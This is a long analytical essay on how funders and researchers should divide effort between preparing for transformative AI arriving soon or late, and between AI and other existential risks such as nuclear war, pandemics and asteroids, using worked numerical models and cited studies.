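| 5,000 | 1,120 | 3,880 | 22% |

Above 150, a fifth of each extra unit goes to soon work, so her own division gets closer to the probabilities as her budget grows. A small funder concentrates and a large one divides, even if they agree about everything else. The general formula for the budget at which she should start to divide is

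p(S)/p(L) × r(L) − r(S)

where r(S) and r(L) are other people's totals. (If the result is negative, she should start with late work.)

A large funder doesn't need to get the division exactly right. Splitting the 500 units evenly achieves 99.8% of the gain from the best division. Splitting them by probability, with 100 for soon work and 400 for late work, achieves 95%. Spending everything on soon work achieves 83%, and spending everything on late work achieves 75%. A small funder loses more by splitting. If she divides 50 units by probability, she achieves only 62% of what she could with soon work alone.

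### Why a small donor should pick one cause

*Giving your all*, by the economist Steven Landsburg (1997), makes the same argument about charity in general: people whose gifts are small relative to the causes they support should give everything to one of them. Landsburg imagines someone who plans to give to CARE, an anti-poverty charity, and then to the American Cancer Society. If she heard that a stranger was also giving to CARE, she would not skip her own gift and go straight to the cancer charity. Her own first gift changes CARE's needs no more than the stranger's does, so it gives her no reason to switch either.

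Donors often say they spread their gifts because they don't know which charity is best. Landsburg replies that the first gift already reflects the donor's best guess under that uncertainty, and that the guess should be the same for the second gift.

His argument has an exception for donors large enough to change the ranking of causes. According to Econlib (2008), a donor would have to be "both extremely wealthy and extremely generous" to turn the world's most important cause into the second most important. Such donors are rare in charity as a whole, but less rare in a field as small as work on one arrival date for AI. Whether a large donor should split also depends on how much more valuable the top cause is at the start. The funder with 150 units has more than everyone else working on the soon scenario combined, but she still shouldn't split her money, because soon work started out 2.5 times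 as valuable. If others were already doing 240 units of soon work, she should start splitting after her first 10.

Landsburg's advice goes wrong if many small donors follow it without knowing what the others are doing. Suppose ten donors with 50 units each all see the same starting totals of 100 and 1,000. All ten choose soon work, and together they achieve 83% of what they could have. If they give one after another and can see the earlier gifts, four give only to soon work and six only to late work, so the group divides its money without any donor splitting a gift and achieves more than 99%.

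### Who should do which work

Ord wants people to divide the work in much the same way. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he argues that governments and the safety community should make sure somebody is preparing for each period in which AI might plausibly arrive, but individuals don't each need to hedge. People well placed to achieve something now should continue. Those with a rare chance to build an institution, or to rise over ten years to a position of influence, shouldn't give it up because AI might arrive first.

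His reason depends more on the differences between people than on the size of anyone's contribution. Suppose one researcher can do three units of soon work a year or one of late work, and a colleague can do one of soon work or three of late work. Together they produce two units of each if both divide their time evenly, but three of each if each does only the work he is better at.

A person can choose by comparing how much more valuable one kind of work is with how much better they are at the other. If a unit of soon work is worth 2.5 times as much as a unit of late work, someone three times as productive at late work should still do late work, but someone equally good at both should do soon work. In a community that has already divided its effort well, a unit of either is worth the same, so everyone can do what they are best at without forming a view about when AI will arrive.

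Because this advice is convenient, people will be tempted to apply it too broadly. Someone's greatest strength is often just whatever she trained in first. A student who hasn't yet developed a particular advantage has much less reason to ignore the ratio than an official two promotions away from running a department.

### Regret is a poor guide

Ord thinks people avoid long projects partly because they imagine spending years on something that AI suddenly makes obsolete. They would feel like a "chump" if that happened, but he points out that the decision could still have been right in expectation. In his essay for Forethought, he accepts a 1 in 5 chance that he would be "kicking" himself over a new book.

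Suppose a writer can either spend five years on a book, which is worth 7 if it comes out before AI arrives and nothing otherwise, or write articles, which are worth 4 whenever AI arrives. If she chooses the book and AI arrives first, she loses the 4 she could have had from the articles. If she chooses the articles and AI arrives after the book would have come out, she loses the extra 3 from the book. To minimize her largest possible regret, she should write the articles. But if there is a 20% chance that AI arrives first, the book has an expected value of 5.6, which is 40% more than the articles.

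The two regrets may also feel different, because abandoning a manuscript is painful and few people grieve over a book they never started. So the writer may avoid the book even when it is the better choice by a much wider margin.

In 2015, Cotton-Barratt thought fear of regret kept people away from work on risks that may arrive soon. In 2026, a person can fear regretting either choice. If she prepares for AI to arrive in 2028, she may look foolish in 2035 if it hasn't, and if she starts a ten-year project, AI may overtake it. Fear of regret therefore doesn't reliably correct a community's mistakes in either direction.

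When a publicised date passes without the predicted catastrophe, the people who publicised it look foolish and lose attention. Cotton-Barratt thought they could guard against this. A funder can count the lost attention, but not the embarrassment, as negative transfer from soon work.

### Caution and differing worldviews

People also give risk aversion as a reason for spreading their effort. A donor may want to be fairly sure that her own money helped, even if that means helping less on average. In the earlier example with ten grants, a 30% chance of the soon scenario and no diminishing returns, putting all ten grants into late work gains an expected 7 points. If her satisfaction grows only with the square root of the points she gains, she will prefer to put about 1.6 grants into soon work and 8.4 into late work. Her expected gain is then about 6.4 points, about 9% less than if she put everything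 into late work.

People may spend their own money like that. But caution on humanity's behalf usually doesn't justify it, since certainty adds no value when the goal is to survive. Caution can matter if some futures in which humanity survives are much worse than others. A funder also has a practical reason for caution if one conspicuous failure would drive away the donors she needs for later work.

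Worldview diversification has a better claim. It means dividing the money among several plausible sets of beliefs and spending each share by the standards of that set, rather than combining them all in one calculation. Suppose a funder who pays for all the work in a field has two advisers. She gives 60% of her trust to the first, who thinks the soon scenario has a 90% chance, and 40% to the second, who thinks it has a 10% chance. If she averages their probabilities, weighted by her trust, she gets 58%, so with logarithmic returns she should spend 58% of her money on soon work. If she instead gives the first adviser 60% of the money and the second 40%, they will spend 54% and 4% of the total on soon work, which also makes 58%.

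So when the disagreement is only about dates, worldview diversification may not change the result. Without diminishing returns, it makes the result worse. Under the averaged forecast, the whole budget would go to work on risks that may arrive soon, and dividing it 60 to 40 would lose 11% of the expected gain.

It is more useful when people disagree about what matters, since there may be no common unit for comparing, say, a lower risk of extinction with a better future for the survivors. It also suits a fund that acts for many donors. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) explains that both of the grantmakers the charity relied on for work on global catastrophic risks are closing their funds. The charity approached eight possible evaluators, and only one, a fund for nuclear weapons policy, was ready for assessment in 2026. Even if that fund passes, the charity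 doesn't expect to give it the Risks and Resilience Fund's entire balance for the last quarter, because donors hold a range of worldviews. It will keep the rest until more assessments in early 2027.

That allows for the donors' differences, but waiting also has a downside, which depends on when the risks arrive. Anyone who expects transformative AI in 2027 will think money does less good if it stays in the bank until that spring.

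### What people think the present division is

Ord suspects that the professionals already working on the transition to advanced AI may have gone beyond hedging and be betting on early arrival. He isn't sure, because it is hard to know everything the field is doing. He bases his suspicion on seeing many more calls for work on very early arrival than on late arrival. Such calls are weak evidence of how much work is being done on each, since people tend to call for work they think is missing.

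He thinks governments make the opposite and bigger mistake of paying far too little attention to early arrival. Wiblin, who interviewed him, added that even officials who expect AI soon seem to change almost nothing about what they do.

If both of Ord's suspicions are right, the two mistakes partly cancel. The value of one more unit of work depends on what everyone else is doing, so a small community surrounded by governments that neglect the soon scenario should lean heavily towards it. In the allocation example, a community with 150 units would put all of them into soon work even if it thought late arrival four times as likely, though to outsiders it would look certain that AI was near. Ord's criticism therefore holds only if the community has done so much soon work that another unit would be worth more on late work, or if its work can't replace what governments are failing to do. The second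 condition seems likely to hold for some things, such as evacuation plans or export controls, which only governments can carry out.

The commenter on Ord's essay who wanted more work on delaying AI said the field doesn't hedge well against early arrival, because much of its research is unlikely to pay off in time. This is compatible with Ord's impression, because a field can devote a lot of resources to early arrival and still choose projects that won't pay off in time.

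Levin isn't sure that the field's spending is far from his leverage-adjusted weights, which put 44% on the years before 2029. But weights of this kind can differ from the best shares. In Multiplier, he bases them partly on how neglected the work is, and work becomes less neglected as people spend money on it. In the allocation example, the first unit of soon work is worth 2.5 times the first unit of late work, which would make the weights 71% for soon work and 29% for late work. Those are the right shares for a budget of about 233, but a smaller budget should put more than 71% into soon work and a larger one should put in less. So even if the field's spending matched Levin's weights exactly, that wouldn't show that the field had divided its effort well.

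### What the spending shows

Very little of this can be settled from published data. In February 2026, 59 leaders and researchers answered a survey before an invitation-only summit on existential risk. Their median date for a 50% chance of AI that could do over 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy was 2033. Those who expected it by 2032 leaned towards spending more on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, and those who expected it later leaned towards spending less. Their forecasts seem to affect which problems they want to fund, but the survey didn't measure how much of the field's work was for each arrival date.

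Coefficient Giving's grants are the largest body of evidence. The funder committed $352 million to AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in August 2026 alone, about as much as in the whole of 2025. Coefficient Giving names several of its recent grants:

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160 million | A new organisation for rigorous alignment research |
| Redwood Research | Over $70 million over two years | Expanding its technical safety research |
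| Epoch AI | $68 million over three years | More benchmarks and data, and new work on the economics of AI |
| An institute set up by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman | $10 million at first | Encouraging top mathematicians to work on AI safety |

These grants are hard to divide between risks that may arrive soon and risks that may arrive late. Redwood's research on controlling untrustworthy AI could be useful within a year. A mathematician who changes field in 2027 may need several years to contribute much. Yet Coefficient Giving approved the mathematician's grant twelve days after the first conversation, as a funder would if it thought time was short. How fast a grant is approved, the years over which it is spent and the arrival date for which it helps most need not match.

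The clearest recent change in the field can look like a bet on early arrival. In August 2026, according to Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds*, EA Funds launched a fund for transformative AI. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* confirms that the new fund replaces the Long-Term Future Fund, which has closed, and that for now it supports biosecurity and nuclear work only where they overlap with AI. The Long-Term Future Fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million, to projects meant to protect humanity's future.

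The change had little to do with forecasts. In *Closing the LTFF*, the outgoing lead explains that the managers had other work they thought more valuable, that small grants need full-time staff, and that many of the grants he most wanted to make were legally complicated. He did not pass the old name on to the new team, because the fund's reputation rested on particular people's judgement. The old fund had also focused mostly on AI risk for several years, so spending changes much less than the name does.

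Even the new fund is likely to do more good if transformative AI doesn't arrive on the earliest dates. It started with about $1 million and typically gives $10,000 to $150,000 to people starting something new. EA Funds expects a wave of donations from people made rich by AI, and wants more organisations to exist by the time the money comes. Suppose a founder gets a first $25,000 at the end of 2026 and needs two years to build a capable organisation. The grant does little good if transformative AI arrives in 2027, and much more if it arrives in 2032.

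A funder could easily get better data by asking her staff whether they would still make each grant if they knew AI would arrive before 2029, and whether they would if they knew it would arrive after 2035. A grant that gets a yes to both questions is general work, while a yes to only the first makes it soon work and a yes to only the second makes it late work. A grant that gets two noes either depends on AI arriving between 2029 and 2035 or shouldn't have been made.

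### How to notice a bad division

The easiest mistake to miss is everyone making the same bet, because each person's choice can look sensible. People can do this without coordinating if they rely on the same forecaster. Levin, for example, says he basically defers to Greenblatt on when AI will reach various abilities, and he also relies on Greenblatt for how important each period is. This is fine for one person, but if a hundred people do it, an error in one forecast misdirects all their work at once, and their agreement adds no evidence that the forecast is right.

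Pooling money can help donors avoid filling the same gap by accident. Most of the old fund's remaining balance will go through Lightcone Commons, a new grantmaking platform whose first round expects to give away $15 million to $25 million. Evaluators rank the projects, and each funder decides which evaluators to follow and how much weight to give each one. Funders who want to support the same project split its cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. This doesn't help if all the evaluators share a forecast.

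There may also be a period that nobody takes responsibility for. At Coefficient Giving, for example, each of the teams that hedge across dates could assume that another is preparing for arrival in 2040. With logarithmic returns, the next unit of work is worth most in a period that nobody is working on. Funders usually find such gaps by waiting for good applications, which fails when nobody has thought of applying. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes a grantmaking team that looks for a missing project, recruits a founder and helps them start quickly. The team has put more of its effort into this as its forecasts have shortened, because many critical gaps had attracted no good applications.

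The third warning sign is that the shares never change. Suppose the funder with 500 units gave 220 to soon work and 280 to late work when she thought the soon scenario had a 20% chance. If new evidence raises that chance to 40%, she should put everything into soon work, and keeping the old division would achieve 14% less than she could. If the chance rises only to 25%, the best division is 300 and 200, but moving to it would add only about 1.5% to what she achieves, which may not justify disrupting her grantees.

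She may also need to change her shares even if her forecast stays the same. If other people double their soon work from 100 to 200, her best division changes from 220 for soon work and 280 for late work to 140 and 360. In a field whose largest funder has roughly tripled its commitments in a year, a division that was right in 2025 is probably out of date. She can correct it only with money she hasn't promised, so a funder who makes three-year grants should keep part of each year's budget uncommitted.

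## Applying the comparison to other existential risks

Cotton-Barratt meant his models to help funders choose between AI and other existential risks, such as pandemics and nuclear war, as well as between AI that may arrive soon and AI that may arrive late. The appendix to his 2015 report compares work on any two existential risks, A and B.

### The general model

One more unit of work on A is worth this many times as much as one more unit on B:

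v(A)/v(B) = p(A)/p(B) × c(A)/c(B) × n(A)/n(B) × r(B)/r(A)

The ratios for probability (p), how much of its usefulness present work keeps (n), and total work (r) are the same as in the AI version. The extra term, c, reflects the range of plausible difficulty. The simple AI version leaves out c because Cotton-Barratt expects it to make little difference.

Suppose that risk A has a 2% probability and risk B has 10%, that people will do ten times as much work on B, and that present work is equally useful for both. If B's difficulty spans twice as many orders of magnitude as A's, c(A)/c(B) is 2. The whole ratio is then 0.2 × 2 × 1 × 10 = 4, so A is the better risk to work on even though it is less likely.

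The growth model has a new term too, the ratio of the rates at which work on the two problems grows:

v(A)/v(B) = p(A)/p(B) × c(A)/c(B) × g(A)/g(B) × h(B)/h(A)

One field may grow faster than another because it attracts supporters more easily. Cotton-Barratt couldn't tell which would grow faster, and thought the ratio of their growth rates was unlikely to be large. That is reasonable when comparing early and late arrival of AI, because work on either appeals to much the same people. It is less safe for unrelated risks, where one field might grow by 25% a year and another by 5%, a ratio of five.

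Logarithmic returns also don't suit a risk where the amount of work needed is known. For example, if an asteroid survey needs 1,000 more nights at a telescope, each night is worth about the same until the survey is complete.

### When humanity has to survive both risks

Soon AI and late AI exclude each other, because transformative AI can arrive for the first time only once. With most other pairs of risks, both can occur. For example, humanity may face an engineered pandemic in the 2030s and a nuclear war in the 2060s, and it has a long future only if it survives both.

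Suppose the early risk has a 10% chance of destroying humanity, and the later risk has a 20% chance if humanity survives the early one. The chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. Cutting the early risk by one percentage point raises this to 72.8%, and cutting the later risk by one point raises it to 72.9%.

| Change | Chance of surviving both | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 × 0.80 = 72.0% | |
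| Early risk falls from 10% to 9% | 0.91 × 0.80 = 72.8% | 0.8 points |
| Later risk falls from 20% to 19% | 0.90 × 0.81 = 72.9% | 0.9 points |

A long future requires humanity to survive both risks, so the early one doesn't deserve priority just because it comes first. The cut to the later risk gains slightly more here because the early risk is smaller. If the early risk were 20% and the later one 10%, the cut to the early risk would gain more.

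Cotton-Barratt's formula needs a correction in such cases. His probabilities are absolute, so p(B) already accounts for the chance that A destroys humanity before B arrives. In the example, p(A) is 10% and p(B) is 0.9 × 20%, or 18%. But the formula counts averting A as a complete success, even though B could still destroy humanity. Removing A would raise the chance of survival by only 8 percentage points, while removing B would raise it by 18. A funder should therefore multiply the value of work on each risk by the chance of surviving all later risks.

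The case for working on the early risk therefore has to rest on neglect and foresight, as it did for soon AI. In the example, these advantages can be small, because a unit of work on the early risk has to reduce it by only 1.125 times as many percentage points as a unit of work would reduce the later risk.

Another reason is that people who survive the early risk get to live through the years before the later one, even if the later one kills everyone. In this example, a one-point cut in the early risk is worth more if those years are worth more than a tenth of the whole future after the later risk. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today will probably think they are, while someone who hopes for millions of years of civilisation will not.

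### How much risk comes later

In *Should We Prioritize Long-Term Existential Risk?* (2020), Michael Dickens argued that people should pay more attention to risks beyond this century. If humanity has a 50% chance of dying out each century, it lasts two centuries on average. Halving the risk gives it four, and halving it again gives it eight, so each halving adds more time than the one before. He also thought most present efforts, such as disarmament treaties, would lose their effect within decades. He suggested building institutions that would keep working to reduce risk.

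The researcher Carl Shulman replied that a constant risk of 50% a century gives humanity a chance of about 1 in 10^3000 of lasting a million years, and nobody should be that certain of extinction. He started from Ord's estimates in *The Precipice*, a one-in-six risk this century and another one in six for the rest of history. He estimated that, on those figures, preventing a catastrophe this century is worth between a sixth and a third less than preventing one after this century's risk has passed.

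That discount doesn't favour postponing the work, because someone deciding now must also allow for the one-in-six chance that nobody survives to benefit from work on later risks. With Ord's figures, cutting either risk by one percentage point raises the overall chance of survival by the same 0.83 points.

Dickens agreed that work on this century's risk would almost certainly be more cost-effective if Ord's numbers were right, but he also considered a case with a 10% risk this century and a 90% risk afterwards, which gives a 9% chance of survival overall. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point would raise that chance by 0.1 points, while cutting the later risk by one point would raise it by 0.9 points. Institutional reform would then have a large advantage, though Dickens didn't think those figures were likely. He gave a one-in-three chance that an extra unit of work explicitly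 aimed at long-term risk beats one aimed at short-term risk.

Another commenter, Pablo Stafforini, suggested that each generation should deal with the risks that only it can influence and leave the rest to its successors. Dickens answered that investing money for those successors might do even more good. Stafforini pointed out that the successors might never exist. In the earlier example, this creates a 10% chance of losing the investment, which a little over two years of returns at 5% would offset. Neglect of the early risk is a stronger reason to spend now than the chance of losing the investment.

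The philosopher David Thorstad extended the argument to many centuries. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, used a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski in which every century has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

v × (1 − r)/r

If the risk is 20% every century, the future is worth four centuries, and if it is 0.1%, the future is worth 999. Cutting only this century's risk by a tenth of its size gains a tenth of a century's value, whether the risk is 20% or 2% a century. Believing that every century is dangerous is therefore not a reason to value risk reduction more highly.

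The result changes if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20% a century for a limited period and then falls to a permanent low level. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, is then worth this many centuries:

| Risk per century after the dangerous period | Dangerous period lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
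| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

*High risk, low reward*, a later version of the argument, compares this with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend and a long life follows, she should spend heavily on staying alive. If it lasts a year, she will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the days she has.

Thorstad thinks the danger is probably not temporary. If he is right, work on existential risk loses value compared with, say, relieving poverty, but late risks don't therefore deserve priority over early ones. Suppose humanity faces ten successive risks of 20% each. Its chance of surviving them all is about 10.7%. Cutting any one risk by a percentage point raises that chance by only 0.13 points, whether the risk comes first or last, while cutting all ten by a point each raises it by 1.4 points. A funder who expects a long series of dangers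 should therefore look for work that reduces many of them at once, which is also the best argument for Dickens's institutions.

### Efforts that succeed or fail together

Suppose one effort has a 50% chance of getting humanity through an early risk, and another has a 50% chance of getting it through a later one. If their successes are independent, humanity survives both risks 25% of the time. If the efforts always succeed or fail together, humanity survives both 50% of the time, even though neither effort is any better at its own task.

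This favours a single strategy, because one institution or method that works against both risks tends to succeed or fail against both together. A single strategy with a 40% chance of handling both risks is better than two independent efforts with a 50% chance each, which have a 25% chance of both succeeding. The a + b test omits this advantage because it assumes that humanity will face only one of the two scenarios.

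The advantage disappears when the risks are AI arriving soon and AI arriving late. Only one of the efforts will be needed, so if each has a 50% chance of working, humanity's chance is 50% however closely their successes are linked. The strategy with a 40% chance is therefore worse.

The success of separate efforts may also already depend on the same conditions. Suppose there is a 50% chance that governments are competent, and each effort has an 80% chance of success if they are and a 20% chance if they aren't. Each effort still has a 50% chance of success overall, but the chance that both succeed is 34%, rather than the 25% it would be if they were independent. A single strategy would therefore need more than a 34% chance of success to do better.

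When any one of several defences against a single risk would be enough, it is a disadvantage if they tend to succeed or fail together, as safety checks do when they share a flaw. In *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022) use the idea of layered defence to support food production that needs little sunlight. A nuclear war threatens humanity's long-term future only if people fail to prevent it, fail to contain it, and fail to feed the survivors. Governments spend most of the money on prevention, so Denkenberger and colleagues expect an extra dollar to do more good if it is spent on feeding survivors.

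### Yearly risks and one-time transitions

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) distinguishes state risk, which builds up for as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition, from transition risk, which comes from a single change. Nuclear weapons are mainly a state risk, because every year with large arsenals brings another chance of war. The arrival of transformative AI is closer to a transition risk, at least if humanity can reach safety afterward.

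For a state risk, no single date separates work on risks that may arrive soon from work on risks that may arrive late. Denkenberger and colleagues put the chance of a full-scale war between the United States and Russia at about 0.6% a year in one version of their model. At that rate, the chance is 11% over twenty years and 26% over fifty, and the danger would continue even after twenty years without a war.

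Starting early therefore has the definite benefit of protection during the extra years. Denkenberger and colleagues estimate that being ready with resilient foods one year earlier would raise the expected value of humanity's long-term future by 0.2% in one version of the model and 0.008% in the other. With a transition, finishing a year before the deadline is little better than finishing a month before it, but finishing a month late may achieve nothing.

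Speeding up technology also affects the two kinds of risk differently. If the yearly danger depends only on how advanced technology is, moving faster shortens the time spent at each dangerous level. For a transition, moving faster may make each step more dangerous. Suppose people pass through the same steps in half the time. If the yearly risk rises by 41%, total risk falls by about 30%. If the yearly risk doubles, the total stays the same, and if it quadruples, the total doubles.

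Trammell and Aschenbrenner also explain why existential risk might rise and then fall. A poor society accepts dangerous technology because it badly needs income. As people grow richer, another dollar matters less to them and survival matters more, so they give up more income for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve for pollution.

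In their model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if each doubling of income adds less to welfare than the last. In their simulation, which uses common economic estimates, the yearly risk is about 0.1% now, rises for another 25 years and then declines. Humanity's chance of survival from now on is 65%. Suddenly advancing technology by ten years raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because humanity skips ten years of risk.

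This is one answer to Thorstad's doubt that the danger is temporary. *High risk, low reward* objects that risk in an earlier model of Aschenbrenner's came from consumption, whereas most people who expect high risk blame technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner made risk depend on technology in their newer model and believe it withstands the objection. But they assume a planner makes the best trade-off between income and safety, and acknowledge that real policy may fall far short of that.

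Their result applies to faster progress in everything at once, including safety, so it is not an argument for racing to build AI. In one of their examples, safety measures improve at a fixed pace while dangerous technology speeds up, and the chance of survival falls to zero. AI resembles that example if alignment research needs a certain number of years whatever AI companies do. They also accept that speed has an ambiguous effect on transition risk, and they support well-targeted safety measures that do little to slow technology in general.

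### Asteroids, climate change, pandemics and nuclear war

In *The Precipice*, Ord suggests giving extra priority to risks that are soon, sudden and sharp. Soon risks leave less time for other people to help, sudden ones leave little time to respond once they begin, and sharp ones are unlikely to be preceded by smaller disasters that could serve as warnings. These are reasons to expect a risk to be neglected, so they are consistent with the survival calculation, which gives the early risk no priority just for being early. The ratings below are rough.

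| Risk | Soon? | Sudden? | Sharp? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impact | Equally likely in any year | Yes, unless astronomers see it coming | No, small impacts are more common |
| Climate change | Mostly late | Mostly gradual, with a small chance of abrupt change | No |
| Engineered pandemic | Yes, and the danger may grow as the tools spread | Fairly, over weeks or months | Partly, since smaller outbreaks may come first |
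| Nuclear war | Possible in any year | Yes | Partly, since a regional war or near miss may come first |
| Transformative AI | Possibly within a few years | Disputed | Disputed, though the incidents of 2026 were warnings |

Asteroids are the simplest case. The EA Forum page on timing describes their risk as spread roughly evenly over time, so the next decade is about as dangerous as any other. The risk is also very small: Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that all natural causes together have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance a year of ending humanity, or about 1 in 8,700 a century. Waiting a decade to act on asteroids therefore adds little risk.

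Delaying some of the work may even be safer. *High risk, low reward* reports that Ord and others oppose research on deflecting asteroids, because people using the same technology for mining or war could send an asteroid towards Earth. A funder can support searching the sky and preparing food supplies without that danger.

Gradual warming leaves decades for governments and companies to respond, so extra work done now will be a small part of the total. The early danger from climate change is a sudden failure of agriculture. Denkenberger and colleagues cite a British government study that put the chance of extreme weather on several continents at about 1% a year and rising. They also consider abrupt regional changes of 10°C within a decade. Emergency food plans help with both but do nothing to limit warming over the next century.

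The same food plans would help after a nuclear war, a huge volcanic eruption or an asteroid impact, since all of these can block the sunlight that crops need. This makes food planning a good candidate for a single strategy across several risks.

Engineered pandemics are partly a state risk and partly a series of transitions. Every year in which many people can make dangerous pathogens adds some danger, and so does each new technique. Some defences cover all of these dangers at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that monitoring wastewater can help detect an outbreak whichever experiment caused it, whereas each laboratory needs its own safety equipment. A funder who expects dangerous biology to spread quickly has reason to build shared detection systems soon, because they will cover more dangers each year.

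For nuclear war, the comparison depends on how neglected each kind of work is. According to Denkenberger and colleagues, governments and others spend billions of dollars a year on prevention, while direct spending on resilient foods had totalled less than $1 million by 2022. A funder who entered one figure for all work on nuclear war into Cotton-Barratt's formula would miss that difference.

### Resilient foods compared with AI safety

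Denkenberger and colleagues made the most detailed numerical comparison. Resilient foods include mushrooms, seaweed, sugar from plant fibre, and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. The plan is to spend roughly $40 million to $100 million on research and preparation so that people could produce these foods on a large scale after a catastrophe.

The analysis used a Monte Carlo model, which draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. Denkenberger chose the inputs for one version of the model, partly from a survey of researchers, and Sandberg chose them for the other.

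| Average input | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of full-scale nuclear war each year | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Loss of humanity's long-term potential from such a war | 42% | 7% |
| Share of that loss that preparation would prevent | 30% | 20% |
| Years for which the preparation stays useful | About 20 | About 75 |

Multiplying the averages gives a rough estimate that preparing for nuclear war saves about 1.5% of the value of humanity's future in the survey version and about 0.5% in Sandberg's version. The full model also includes smaller food shortages, and subtracts a small amount in case a backup food plan makes leaders less afraid of nuclear war.

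For AI safety, the model gives an average risk of about 5%. It assumes that around 500 researchers will be working on safety when dangerous AI arrives, that doubling their work would prevent 3% of catastrophes, and that a researcher's career costs $6 million. Each new researcher attracts others, for a total of 2.3 researchers. Both sides of the model have logarithmic returns, so the first dollars spent on foods do far more good than the last.

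| Money for resilient foods | Survey version: times as cost-effective as AI safety | Probability that foods are better | Sandberg's version: times as cost-effective | Probability that foods are better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The next dollar | 400 | 98% | 100 | 99% |
| Average over the programme | 20 | 92% | 10 | 97% |
| The 100 millionth dollar | 6 | 84% | 3 to 4 | 93% |

The high probabilities reflect only the uncertainty inside the model. Only 8 of the 32 researchers answered the survey. Two had co-written the paper, and four were affiliated with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, an organisation that promotes resilient foods. Denkenberger and colleagues warn that this could have made the results too favourable and that uncertainty about the theory is even larger.

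The AI inputs also predate the 2026 forecasts. If a funder puts the risk from AI at 30% instead of 5% and changes nothing else, the next dollar in the survey version would still be more than sixty times as cost-effective as AI safety, but the 100 millionth dollar would have almost no advantage. The study therefore supports a small programme much more strongly than a large one.

Denkenberger and colleagues recommend spending most of the money within a few years, because the catastrophe could happen at any time and experts on biofuels or food production could start reducing the risk at once, without years of training. In 2014, Ord gave the opposite advice, which was to build up a community before doing most of the direct work.

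### How AI changes the other risks

The value of this work also depends on when AI arrives. Denkenberger and colleagues say that AI able to do everything people can would make resilient foods useless, either by destroying humanity or by providing much better technology. On Ord's forecast, a food plan that would otherwise stay useful for twenty years would stay useful for at most about thirteen on average, losing a third of its value. If AI were certain to arrive in three years, the plan would lose 85% of its value.

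AI might end the other risks. Shulman points out that part of the risk Ord assigns to later centuries is the chance that AI arrives then. If humanity survives the transition to AI this century, it will no longer face that danger and will probably have gained the means to control others. *High risk, low reward* mentions but does not assess a version of this argument in which AI puts civilisation under a single authority able to manage every existential risk.

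AI could also make other risks worse, for example by helping people design pathogens or by giving a country that fears falling behind a reason to attack its rival first. Suppose other risks have a 0.3% chance of destroying humanity each year, and AI arrives in ten years with a 20% risk of its own. Humanity then has a 78% chance of surviving the century if AI ends the other risks, but a 45% chance if AI doubles them for the remaining ninety years.

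A funder could support a project that halves the other risks until AI arrives, or one that halves them afterwards. If AI ends the other risks, the early project raises the chance of survival by about 1.2 percentage points and the late one adds nothing. If AI doubles them, the early project adds 0.7 points and the late one adds 14. If these are the only two possibilities, the late project is worth more when the chance of doubling is above about 8%. But people will have ninety years after AI arrives to work on the risks that remain, and only ten years to work on the risks before it. If ten times as much work will go into the late problem, and an extra dollar there does a tenth as much good, the threshold rises to about 62%.
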